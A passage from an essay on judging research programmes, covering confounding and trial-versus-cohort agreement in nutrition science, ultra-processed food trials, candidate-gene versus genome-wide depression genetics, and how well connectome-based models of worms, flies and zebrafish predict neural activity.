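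The result is usually a risk ratio, the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other. A risk ratio of 0.9 means a 10% lower risk. (A hazard ratio is similar but also takes account of when people fall ill or die.)

Errors in reported diets can change a study's conclusion. *Meat consumption and mortality* followed 448,568 European adults, of whom 26,344 had died by June 2009. Those who ate at least 160 grams of red meat a day had a hazard ratio of 1.14 compared with those who ate 10 to 20 grams, and for processed meat the ratio was 1.44. After the researchers corrected for reporting errors, only the association with processed meat remained statistically significant. Random errors usually make an association look weaker than it is, but systematic errors, such as heavier people understating how much they eat, can bias it in either direction.

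**Confounding**, a harder problem, occurs when people who eat differently also differ in other ways that affect their health. In an invented example, red meat is harmless, but 40% of heavy meat eaters smoke and only 20% of light meat eaters do. During the study, 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers die.

- Of 1,000 heavy meat eaters, 80 smokers and 60 non-smokers die, a total of 140.
- Of 1,000 light meat eaters, 40 smokers and 80 non-smokers die, a total of 120.

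The risk ratio is 140 ÷ 120 = 1.17, about the same as the one for red meat in the European study. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing smokers with smokers, but only if they asked about smoking and got accurate answers. Stadelmaier, Bantle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies*, rated just over half of the cohort results they examined as having a high or very high risk of bias, mostly because of poor control of confounding. A larger cohort does not reduce confounding, just as it does not reduce Meehl's crud factor.

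### One question analyzed 1,208 ways

Researchers also have great freedom in how they analyze a cohort. Young and Miller (2014) point out in *Are Medical Articles True on Health, Disease?* that ten possible adjustment variables allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different adjustments, because an analyst can include or omit each one. The analyst also chooses which participants to include and which statistical model to use.

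In 2024, Wang, Zeraatkar and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in studies of whether unprocessed red meat affects the risk of death. They used a **specification curve analysis**: they collected the methods that earlier studies had used, combined them in different ways, and ran the combinations on a single dataset. Their conference abstract, *Interpreting the results of observational studies in the context of variation*, reports 1,208 analyses of 10,661 participants in a US health survey.

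The median hazard ratio was 0.94, which would mean slightly fewer deaths among people who ate more red meat. Individual estimates ranged from 0.51, about half the risk of death, to 1.75, a 75% higher risk, according to The Hospitalist. Only 48 analyses, or 4%, were statistically significant. Of these, 40 suggested that red meat lowers the risk of death and 8 that it raises it. Zeraatkar pointed out that 4% is about what one would expect if red meat had no effect.

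That doesn't prove red meat is harmless. The European meat study had over forty times as many participants, and a survey of 10,661 people could easily miss a hazard ratio of 1.14. The 1,208 analyses also use the same people, so they are not independent evidence. And published methods are not equally good, since an analysis that ignores an important confounder deserves less weight than one that adjusts for it.

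The work shows that a single significant result from a survey of this size is weak evidence, because another team could have used the same data to publish the opposite result. A reviewer can ask for a specification analysis of any important claim. But if the survey did not record some confounder, all 1,208 analyses share the same bias, and only a different kind of study can reveal it.

### Observational claims tested in trials

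Stanley Young and Alan Karr looked for observational claims that researchers had later tested in randomized trials. In 2011 they reported that 12 articles in prominent journals had tested 52 such claims, including some about vitamin D and calcium, and that none held up. Young and Miller add that in five cases the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the treatments had an effect, chance would produce only about one such reversal, so some probably did harm. Trials have found, for instance, that high doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A increase mortality.

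Schwingshackl, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021) reached a much more favorable conclusion in *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials*. They searched for systematic reviews of trials, matched them with reviews of cohort studies on similar questions, and found 97 pairs, based on more than 950 trials and 750 cohort studies. For each pair with a yes-or-no outcome, such as death or a diagnosis, they calculated:

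Ratio of risk ratios = risk ratio in the trials ÷ risk ratio in the cohort studies

A ratio of 1 means the trials and cohorts agree. If the risk ratio is 0.90 in the cohorts and 0.95 in the trials, for example, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The average over 71 pairs was 1.09, and it depended on what the trials and cohorts had compared.

| Trials tested | Cohort studies measured | Average ratio | Likely range for a new comparison |
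|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | Diet | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Supplements | Supplements | 1.08 | 0.95 to 1.23 |
| Supplements | Diet | 1.07 | 0.65 to 1.75 |
| Supplements | Nutrient levels in the body | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.77 |
| All pairs | | 1.09 | 0.81 to 1.46 |

The largest disagreement came from comparing supplements with nutrient levels in the body, and vitamin D accounted for much of the variation in those comparisons. Skin makes vitamin D in sunlight, so people may have high levels because they are healthy enough to spend a lot of time outdoors, and a pill does not produce that health.

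Much of the contrast with Young and Karr comes from how each team chose and scored its cases. Young and Karr took claims from prominent journals, which are more likely to publish striking results, and such results tend to shrink on retesting. Schwingshackl and colleagues included many questions on which the cohort studies had found little or nothing, and counted it as agreement when a trial also found nothing.

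The two standards can also score the same result differently. Suppose the risk ratio is 0.90 in the cohort studies and 0.97 in a trial whose margin of error includes 1. The claim fails by Young and Karr's standard, but the ratio of the risk ratios is only 1.08, a small difference by the other standard. The difference is small partly because effects in this field are small. If cohort studies typically found a 10% lower risk and trials found no effect, the ratio would still be only 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11.

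Large errors that cancel out can also produce an average near 1. If cohort studies report a risk ratio of 0.85, the overall range in the table implies that trials could find anything from 0.69, a large benefit, to 1.24, a clear harm. The range for diet compared with diet is much narrower, but Schwingshackl and colleagues looked at this breakdown only after noticing how much the results varied, so it needed a fresh test.

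Stadelmaier and colleagues matched individual trials with individual cohort studies and left out pairs that compared, say, supplements with diet. The average ratio for 54 pairs was 1.00, but the likely range was 0.64 to 1.56, and for diet compared with diet it was 0.54 to 1.64. The average agreement held up, but the range was wider than previously found, perhaps because single studies vary more than reviews that combine many of them.

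The average ratio is also a poor test of whether cohort studies identify the right foods. On a logarithmic scale, it is roughly the average trial result minus the average cohort result, so it would stay almost the same if someone re-paired the studies at random and compared, for example, a trial of a low-fat diet with a cohort study of selenium.

Agreement in direction is more informative because it depends on how the studies are paired. The trial and the cohort study pointed the same way in 32 of the 54 pairs, which is no better than chance. About 70% of the trials and 74% of the cohort studies suggested a benefit, so unrelated results would agree in about 32 pairs ((0.70 × 0.74 + 0.30 × 0.26) × 54).

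That is a harsh result, but many of the true effects may be close to zero, in which case the direction of a trial's result is mostly luck. Eight of the ten pairs with a continuous outcome agreed in direction. A better check would be a placebo test like the one McDonald and Shalizi ran on economic data. Researchers could shuffle the pairs many times and see whether the real pairs agree more closely than the shuffled ones.

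### Ioannidis's call for reform and the replies

In 2018 John Ioannidis, who studies the reliability of medical research, called for radical reform of nutritional epidemiology. He argued that the published associations are too large to be believable as causal effects. If they were causal, eating a dozen hazelnuts a day would add about twelve years to a person's life. He and a colleague, Trepanowski, also listed prominent associations that large trials had not confirmed, including those for vitamins C, D and E, selenium, calcium and low-fat diets.

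Nutrition epidemiologists have several replies. Satija and colleagues argued that when a trial does manage to test a claim about diet and disease, its results usually agree with those of cohort studies. Schwingshackl and colleagues objected that the list of failures was not based on a systematic search, and reported that their own findings were closer to Satija's view. Stadelmaier and colleagues thought influential papers on both sides had picked their examples selectively.

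The epidemiologists also point out weaknesses in the trials. Most diet trials are short, while chronic diseases take decades to develop, and participants often return to their old eating habits. A supplement trial may also recruit people who already get enough of the nutrient. Schwingshackl and colleagues give the example of selenium, for which cohort studies usually include people with a wider range of levels than trials do.

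These objections are reasonable, but researchers could use them to rescue almost any claim. The selenium explanation is better than an excuse only if researchers test its prediction that supplements will help people whose levels are low.

A finding can keep gaining citations after trials have contradicted it. In 1993 two cohort studies reported that people who took vitamin E supplements for two years had a risk of cardiovascular disease about 40% lower than those who took none. Later trials found no benefit. *Persistence of contradicted claims in the literature* examined how researchers responded to this and similar failures. Defenders of vitamin E blamed biases in the studies, and differences in participants and treatments. An influential paper had recommended beta-carotene for preventing cancer, and 62.5% of the articles that cited it in 2006 were still favorable, long after trials had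 contradicted the claim. Those favorable articles did not discuss the contradicting evidence.

*Young and Karr propose ways to improve how observational studies are conducted* (2011) describes a proposed remedy for some of these problems. Researchers would split their data in two when they submit a paper. The journal would accept or reject the paper based on the first part alone, then publish the results from the second part as an addendum. This would expose claims that came from trying many analyses, and journals could no longer reject a paper because its result didn't hold in the second part. Confounding would remain undetected, because the same confounders affect both parts of the data.

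Ioannidis's criticism is strongest for associations between single foods and small differences in risk, where modest confounding could account for the whole effect. It is a weaker argument for relying only on trials. Nobody is likely to run a trial in which thousands of people follow an assigned diet for thirty years, so the answers to some questions about diet will always depend partly on observational studies.

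### Vitamins, folic acid and trans fat

Nutrition researchers have also made some of the most useful discoveries in medicine. In the early twentieth century, many doctors thought pellagra, a disease that causes skin damage, dementia and death, was an infection. Joseph Goldberger believed it came from a poor diet. In 1915 he produced it in healthy prisoners by restricting what they ate, which the infection theory gave no reason to expect. Other researchers later identified the missing vitamin as niacin and used it to cure patients. Researchers also traced scurvy and beriberi to vitamin deficiencies.

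Folic acid is a more recent success. Observational studies suggested that women who got too little of this vitamin were more likely to have babies with neural tube defects, which are serious malformations of the brain or spine. In a 1991 British trial, folic acid supplements prevented roughly 70% of new cases among women who had already had an affected pregnancy. Many countries now require millers to add it to flour. Schwingshackl and colleagues' comparison for folate and neural tube defects gives a ratio of 0.84, but the uncertainty range of 0.39 to 1.81 is too wide for us to learn much from it about how well cohort studies estimate the benefit.

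No trial tested whether trans fats, which manufacturers made by partly hardening vegetable oils, caused heart attacks. In 1990 Dutch researchers fed volunteers controlled diets and found that trans fat raised the harmful form of cholesterol and lowered the protective one. Cohort studies then linked trans fat to heart disease. Feeding trials can't show what happens over decades and cohort studies can't rule out confounding, but the two are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Meehl recommended looking for this kind of agreement between different sorts of evidence.

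Not all of these successes came from questionnaire studies of chronic disease. Deficiency diseases have large effects that can appear within months and disappear with treatment. Goldberger's success therefore does not show that researchers can detect a 10% difference in cancer risk by asking people how often they eat eggs. The trans fat findings are the best evidence for the cohort method, and feeding trials gave them strong independent support.

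### Risky predictions about ultra-processed food

The field's most prominent recent hypothesis is that industrial processing makes food harmful in ways that the food's calories, sugar, fat and fiber do not explain. It relies on the Nova system, which classifies foods by the extent and purpose of their processing. Ultra-processed foods are factory-made products that typically combine isolated starches, oils or proteins with additives rarely found in home kitchens. They supply 55% of the calories Americans eat.

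*When Ultra-Processed Foods are Eaten* calls the association between ultra-processed food and obesity one of the most consistently replicated findings in nutritional epidemiology. This consistency adds less evidence than it seems to if each new cohort has the same confounders. But the hypothesis that processing itself matters does make a risky prediction, that two diets with the same nutrients should have different effects if they differ in processing. On a purely nutrient-based theory, the effects should be the same.

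Kevin Hall and colleagues tested this in 2019. Twenty adults lived in a research clinic and ate an ultra-processed diet for two weeks and an unprocessed one for two weeks, in random order. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, which reanalyzes the trial, reports that participants were offered about twice as much food as they needed, from menus matched across the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, sodium and fiber. They ate as much as they wanted. On the ultra-processed diet, they ate 508 more calories a day and gained weight.

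The diets were not fully matched. Kelly Young, in a summary for doctors, noted that they differed in added sugar, saturated fat and insoluble fiber. Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, adds that the diets contained very different foods, such as ravioli in one and baked cod in the other. The trial therefore showed that people ate more on this ultra-processed diet, but it did not show that processing was the reason. Louie finds the same weakness in three later trials. In one, from Copenhagen, the unprocessed diet had almost four times as much fiber per calorie.

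A larger trial in England, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, gave 55 overweight adults two eight-week diets that both followed national nutrition advice. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference was in the predicted direction, but they lost weight on both diets, so ultra-processed food does not always cause weight gain. Louie points out that nobody dropped out while on the ultra-processed diet, compared with 18% on the other, which matters for dietary advice.

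Commentators have also disagreed about what the English trial found. Louie reports that LDL cholesterol, the harmful form, was better on the ultra-processed diet. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, which is more favorable to the hypothesis, reports that it was better on the minimally processed diet. Reviewers should take such results from the original trial, because a summary may reflect its author's side of the debate.

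*The Influence of Ultraprocessed Food Consumption on Energy Intake in Emerging Adulthood* found that an ultra-processed diet had no overall effect on how much 27 people aged 18 to 25 ate at a meal. An exploratory analysis suggested that those aged 18 to 21 ate more after that diet. This result is only a reason to test the idea properly, which the researchers could do by predicting the same difference in a new sample.

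In 2026, researchers at Virginia Tech matched meals more closely. They gave 57 healthy-weight adults an ultra-processed meal and a less processed one that were nearly identical on a dozen nutritional measures (Dolan, 2026, *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin*). The ultra-processed meal produced a larger rise in insulin and a slower shift toward burning carbohydrates. This is the best evidence so far that processing has an effect beyond nutrients, because a nutrient-based theory would not predict this difference.

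The result is still far from showing that processing causes obesity. It concerns insulin after one meal, not weight or disease, and the participants liked the two kinds of food equally and bid similar amounts of money for them. The result also fits a narrower theory, that the body absorbs food differently when manufacturers break down its physical structure. On that theory, some ultra-processed foods would be harmless, and a homemade food with the same broken-down structure would have the same effect.

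Some researchers have begun to test such mechanisms directly. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, gave 41 people two ultra-processed diets for two weeks each, one with textures people eat quickly and one with textures they eat slowly. Eating speed affected how many calories they consumed throughout the trial. Since both diets were ultra-processed, the Nova category cannot explain the difference in intake. Hall has also moved in this direction, arguing in an interview, IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, for studying texture, energy density and eating speed instead of looking for a tidy definition.

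The definition of ultra-processed food is a serious weakness. *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* (Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes, 2026) describes a study that applied four definitions of highly processed food to the same 7,447 people and, under each, divided them into fifths by how much of it they ate. Nova matched each of the other definitions on which fifth a person belonged in for only 28% to 32% of people, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Higher consumption was associated with higher body mass index under Nova but not under the other three. Researchers could therefore defend the hypothesis against a bad result by changing what counts as ultra-processed.

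The hypothesis has made novel predictions, and one close test of them succeeded, so it is better supported than many claims about single foods. The work on mechanisms has progressed most. If texture and eating speed explain the extra calories, the broad claim about processing will have been useful mainly because it led researchers to those mechanisms. A long trial that matches diets on nutrients, texture and eating speed would show whether processing itself has any further effect.

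### From candidate genes to genome-wide studies

Human geneticists have already been through a crisis of this kind. In the 1990s and 2000s, many of them looked for the causes of depression in **candidate genes**, genes whose known function made them plausible causes. They checked whether some variant of a candidate gene was more common in people with depression. A gene that affects serotonin, a chemical that many antidepressants act on, was a natural choice.

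By 2013 a search for genetic association studies of depression returned more than 1,500 publications, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. But few groups agreed with each other. In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidates in much larger samples, some with hundreds of thousands of people. They found little evidence that any of the 18 was related to depression, according to *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders*. They also compared the candidates with other genes, which amounts to a placebo test, and the candidates as a group did no better.

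The replacement was the **genome-wide association study**, in which researchers test variants across the whole genome instead of picking a few in advance. They may run about a million independent tests, and the usual 5% threshold would then produce about 50,000 false positives. They therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept only results that would arise by chance with a probability below 0.00000005. A threshold this strict requires very large samples, which research groups could get only by pooling their data.

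In 2016, *Epigenetic Modifications of Major Depressive Disorder* still described these studies as another method that had failed to find the genes for depression. A reviewer who counted only discoveries might have stopped the funding. But geneticists explained the early failures by proposing that depression depends on very many variants with tiny effects, which implied that larger samples would find them. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, reports that large studies have now done so, identifying dozens to hundreds of locations in the genome, each with a very small effect.

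Candidate-gene researchers responded to their failures differently. Many proposed that a gene mattered only in certain circumstances, such as for people who had lived through stressful events. This could have been a good revision because it made new predictions, but Border and colleagues found no support for those predictions either.

Outsiders could have seen several warning signs before 2019, including small sample sizes. *The Genetics of Major Depression* cites an analysis that combined 39 studies of the best-known serotonin gene, with a total of 6,836 patients, or about 175 per study. The combined effect was so small that a single study would have needed nearly 9,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A study of 175 patients could reach significance only by luck or by greatly overestimating the effect. When small studies keep reporting effects they should rarely be able to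 detect, a reviewer should suspect that researchers have tried many analyses or left failures unpublished.

Another sign was that the list of genes kept growing while the old disputes remained open. Researchers added new candidates and new conditions but had no agreed set of results that the next study could rely on. Genome-wide researchers, by contrast, can combine their findings into a score that predicts risk in people who were not in the original study, and the score would fail to do this if the findings were false.

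Parts of nutrition research show similar signs, such as flexible analysis and contradicted claims that survive in the literature. Small samples are less of a problem because many cohorts are already very large, so the geneticists' solution is less useful here. Laboratories can read genes accurately, and genes don't change when a person starts exercising or quits smoking, whereas diets can change with such habits and researchers mostly rely on people to report what they eat. A larger questionnaire study therefore gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture of diet, confounding and misreporting. Nutrition researchers are likely to gain more from objective measures of what people eat and from controlled feeding trials than from recruiting another hundred thousand participants.

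## Connectomics: telling more data from more understanding

The data in connectomics have improved enormously, unlike those in nutrition research, so we can use the field to see how much understanding good data bring. A **connectome** is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses through which they signal to one another. A reviewer of the field needs to record its output (the maps researchers have made) separately from its predictive yield (what anyone has correctly predicted from those maps).

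### How researchers make a connectome

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the usual method:

1. Preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals and cut it into slices, often only tens of nanometers thick.
2. Photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.
3. Use software to align the images and trace each neuron from slice to slice.
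4. Have people check the tracing and correct its mistakes.

The result is a very large table of numbers, which *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) writes as a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Some versions add a plus or minus sign to show whether neuron j excites or inhibits neuron i. The matrix does not give the strength of each synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of each neuron.

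The field's hard core is the assumption that wiring constrains function tightly enough to predict or explain activity and behavior. An encouraging case is the fruit fly's internal compass, a physical ring of neurons connected so that activity moves around it as the fly turns. Mineault adds that fly brains vary little between individuals, while learning shapes more of what the mammalian cortex does. The assumption could therefore hold for flies but not for mice.

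The protective belt contains assumptions about everything the matrix leaves out. The main rivals are models built from recordings of activity, without using the wiring.

### Larger and cheaper maps

Researchers published the first connectome in 1986, for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The next famous landmark was the FlyWire map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons (Rivera, 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*). Correcting the first version of that map took 33 person-years, according to Mineault. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls this map a functional wiring diagram because it combines wiring with recorded activity.

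The newest maps cover the fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the counterpart of a spinal cord. According to *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), earlier maps covered the two separately, so researchers could follow only a minority of the roughly 3,100 neurons that link them. On September 3, 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and cord, made with the Janelia research center, and described it as the largest brain map to date.

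Costs have fallen just as impressively. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron and that recent maps of young zebrafish cost about $100. At the worm's price, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost over $1 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million to image a mouse brain and $7–21 billion to correct the tracing by hand. The corrections alone would still cost $100–300 per neuron.

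Connectomics is a clear success by output. A complete fly map has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm's, at a small fraction of the cost per neuron. These figures show that researchers have become much better at making maps, but not whether wiring predicts anything.

### The worm: wiring compared with measured signals

Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder explained in *From the connectome to brain function* (2013) why a wiring diagram does not determine activity. Neurons with the same connections can behave differently because their electrical properties differ. Chemicals called neuromodulators also change how neurons respond, so one diagram contains many possible circuits. A standard example is the cluster of neurons that controls a crab's stomach. Neuromodulators strengthen some of its connections and weaken others, so the active circuit depends on which chemicals are present.

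This argument shows that wiring could be a poor guide. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how poor it is in practice. They genetically altered worms so that light could activate a neuron and active neurons glowed, then activated one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded how the others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

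To find out what the wiring predicted, they simulated the same experiment. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, guessed from gene activity whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and used common assumptions about timing. They compared the predicted and measured responses with a standard score:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions ÷ squared errors from always predicting the average)

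A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average response scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0, so they were less accurate than this very simple baseline. When Randi and colleagues chose the connection strengths and signs that best fitted their own measurements, using only connections in the map, agreement improved but was still poor.

The wiring did contain some information. Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other than distant ones, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But many directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some unconnected pairs showed a strong one.

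Randi and colleagues suspected that part of the mismatch came from neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that drift between neurons without crossing a synapse. This could have been a convenient excuse, since no connectome shows such signals, but they tested it on 18 mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses better than those of ordinary worms, although still poorly. A neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing connections, strongly affected three types of neuron in ordinary worms. In the mutants, these effects shrank or disappeared. By Lakatos's standard this was a good revision, because it correctly predicted where the effects would weaken or disappear.

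The experiment has limits. The researchers held the worms still, and the genetic changes made them sluggish even when free. A simulation with better assumptions might also have scored higher. But later work has not eliminated the mismatch between simulated and measured activity. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) grouped the worm's neurons by how they synchronized in a wiring-based simulation, and these groups differed meaningfully from those in the measured signals.

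### The fly: predicting which neurons trigger feeding

Wiring has done much better in the fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map with a deliberately crude model. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. When neuron j fires, the voltage of neuron i changes by:

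W × sⱼ × (number of synapses from j to i)

Here sⱼ is +1 if neuron j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. W is the effect of a single synapse. It is the same throughout the brain and was the only free parameter. The other values came from earlier studies of flies, from the map, or from software that predicts which chemical each neuron releases. By Worrall's test, a model with so little room for adjustment deserves a lot of credit for any success.

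The researchers focused on MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis when the fly tastes sugar. They first ran a placebo test. With the real wiring, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second made MN9 fire in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100.

Next they activated 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the proboscis to move.

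| | Proboscis moved | Did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Always answering "no" would have been correct for 92, because only 14 types moved the proboscis, so the model's positive predictions are more impressive than its overall accuracy. Ten of the 11 types it flagged moved the proboscis, compared with the one or two expected if 11 were picked at random. The model flagged 71% of the types that moved the proboscis and about 1% of those that didn't, so a positive prediction multiplied the odds that a type moved it by roughly 66. That figure is rough because it depends on a single false alarm. These results are for simulated neurons firing 50 times a second. At 200 times a second, the model produced five more false alarms.

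Some of the failures were informative. The model missed a cell type called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding. The researchers guessed that Usnea uses neuropeptides, so they blocked a gene it would need to process them. This had the same effect on feeding as silencing the neuron. Another miss probably comes from the model's design. The simulated neurons are silent unless activated, so inhibiting them does nothing, whereas inhibition can quiet a real neuron that is already active.

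The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons labeled Ir94e, whose role in feeding was unknown, would discourage feeding but would not stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts. This is a novel prediction in the strict sense, and it came almost entirely from the wiring.

A tougher baseline would still be useful. Shuffling all the connection strengths destroys nearly all the order in the wiring, so almost any roughly correct map should do better than a shuffled one. A rule that only counted the steps between each cell type and MN9 might do nearly as well as the simulation. If it did, the results would still support the map but would be little evidence that the simulation adds anything to it.

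Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) added a different constraint. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, they built a network of 64 types of visual neuron with the fly's wiring and trained it on a visual task. They reasoned that because the fly needs to detect motion, the settings the wiring leaves open should be ones that make the network good at detecting it. The trained network predicted activity across the fly's motion-detecting system. This success depended on the wiring and the task together. To separate their contributions, researchers can train networks with altered wiring on the same task and test whether they predict the recordings equally well.

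Other researchers have published predictions before anyone tested them. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, inferred from wiring alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system respond to the local orientation of what the fly is looking at and help it see shapes. A funder can't count this as a success until recordings from the cells confirm it, but a reviewer should collect dated, specific claims like this one.

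The fly and worm results conflict less than they appear to. Shiu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about a well-studied pathway from taste to movement, while Randi and colleagues asked the much harder question of how strongly thousands of pairs of neurons affect one another. Wiring seems good enough to find the important neurons in a pathway with a clear input and output, but there is little evidence that it can predict activity across a whole nervous system. Neuropeptides may also be unusually important in worms because they spread quickly through such a small body.

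### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself, and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company claimed to have connected a complete brain emulation to a virtual body, and people associated with the company spoke of having "uploaded" a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to match them by reproducing their internal causes. A video of the fly's behavior can't show that the model reproduces those causes.

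Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published after the video, makes much more modest claims. The team combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model and an existing virtual body. (Philip Shiu now works at Eon and is an author of the brain emulation report.) The brain model sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "groom", to separate controllers that move the legs and had already learned to imitate a fly's movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain. Eon calls the visual input "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behavior. Eon also states that the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's behavior.

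Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues posted a placebo test, *The digital sphinx* (2026). They connected a virtual fly's body to a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons, then trained an artificial network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The fly walked even though worms have no legs, so walking in a system trained this way is no evidence that the brain model is right.

The test of a worm driving a fly is less decisive than it sounds. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* asked for further controls with shuffled and random networks. One pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the training may have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's circuit. It is also unclear how closely the test matches what Eon did. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, while Eon describes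 imitation learning and connections set by hand. In the same article, Shiu accepted that Eon's result is not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

Eon showed that existing models can run together in a loop, with the body's movements changing what the brain senses. The brain model's contribution to feeding and grooming came from the 2024 work. To test whether the wiring matters in the new system, the team could shuffle it, leave the controllers unchanged, and see whether the simulated fly still finds its food.

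More demonstrations followed the release of the male fly map in September, including a virtual fly that plays a video game. Mineault examined those with available source code and found that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The game-playing fly had learned one music track and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

Announcements about mammalian brains need the same care. The Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of mouse cortex for "virtual experiments". The simulation's size and detail are measures of output. A virtual experiment becomes evidence about the cortex when someone performs the real experiment and gets a matching result.

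### A forecasting contest for a zebrafish brain

Weather forecasters have long compared their predictions with what happened next, and neuroscientists have begun to do the same. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a young zebrafish for two hours while it watched nine kinds of moving or flashing display. Contestants see either a few seconds or a few minutes of activity and must predict the next half minute for every neuron. The score is the average absolute difference between predicted and actual activity. Contestants may train their models on 70% of the data for eight of the displays, and the organizers reserve all data from the ninth for testing.

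The organizers included two simple baselines. One repeats each neuron's recent average, and the other uses the neuron's usual response to the display. The first models they tried generally beat both baselines but left room for improvement.

None of these models used the fish's wiring, so their success is not yet evidence for or against connectomics. But researchers are now mapping the brain of the same fish. Once they have the map, they could run the best forecasting model without wiring, with the real wiring, and with shuffled wiring. If the real wiring gives clearly better forecasts than both alternatives, the bet on connectomics will have passed a severe test in a vertebrate. However, Lueckmann and colleagues found that their time-series models may make too little use of information about other neurons, and wiring can improve a forecast only if the model can use that information.

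So far, the comparisons look like this:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worm: size of responses (Randi and colleagues) | Always predicting the average | Wiring-based model lost |
| Worm: which neurons are active together (Randi and colleagues) | Predictions from measured signals | Wiring-based model lost |
| Fly: sugar activates MN9 (Shiu and colleagues) | Shuffled wiring | Real wiring won, 100% to 1% |
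| Fly: cell types that move the proboscis (Shiu and colleagues) | Always answering "no" | Wiring-based model won, 101 to 92 |
| Zebrafish: next half minute of activity (Lueckmann and colleagues) | Recent average or usual response | Models without wiring won; wiring untested |

### A microprocessor as a known-answer test

Even a perfect map with perfect predictions might not produce understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) examined this possibility by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip whose workings were already known, the MOS 6502, which was used in early home computers and game consoles. Others had already photographed the chip and mapped the connections among all 3,510 of its transistors, which amounts to a complete connectome. A simulation based on this map can run old video games, and Jonas and Kording used three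 of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviors".

Engineers know exactly how this chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs an operation such as adding two stored numbers, and saves the result. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead to a description like that.

- **Wiring analysis.** An algorithm sorted transistors into several types by their connections. Some types matched real roles, but the chip has only one physical kind of transistor.
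- **Damage.** They disabled transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,560 stopped every game from starting, and removing any of 1,565 had no effect. Some of the others stopped only one game, which might suggest a "Donkey Kong transistor". In fact, these transistors perform simple operations that one game happened to need.
- **Tuning.** A few transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although none of those examined was directly involved in setting it.
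- **Rhythms.** Average activity in parts of the chip had rhythms much like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
- **Influence between regions.** A statistical method found some real influences between parts of the chip and missed others.
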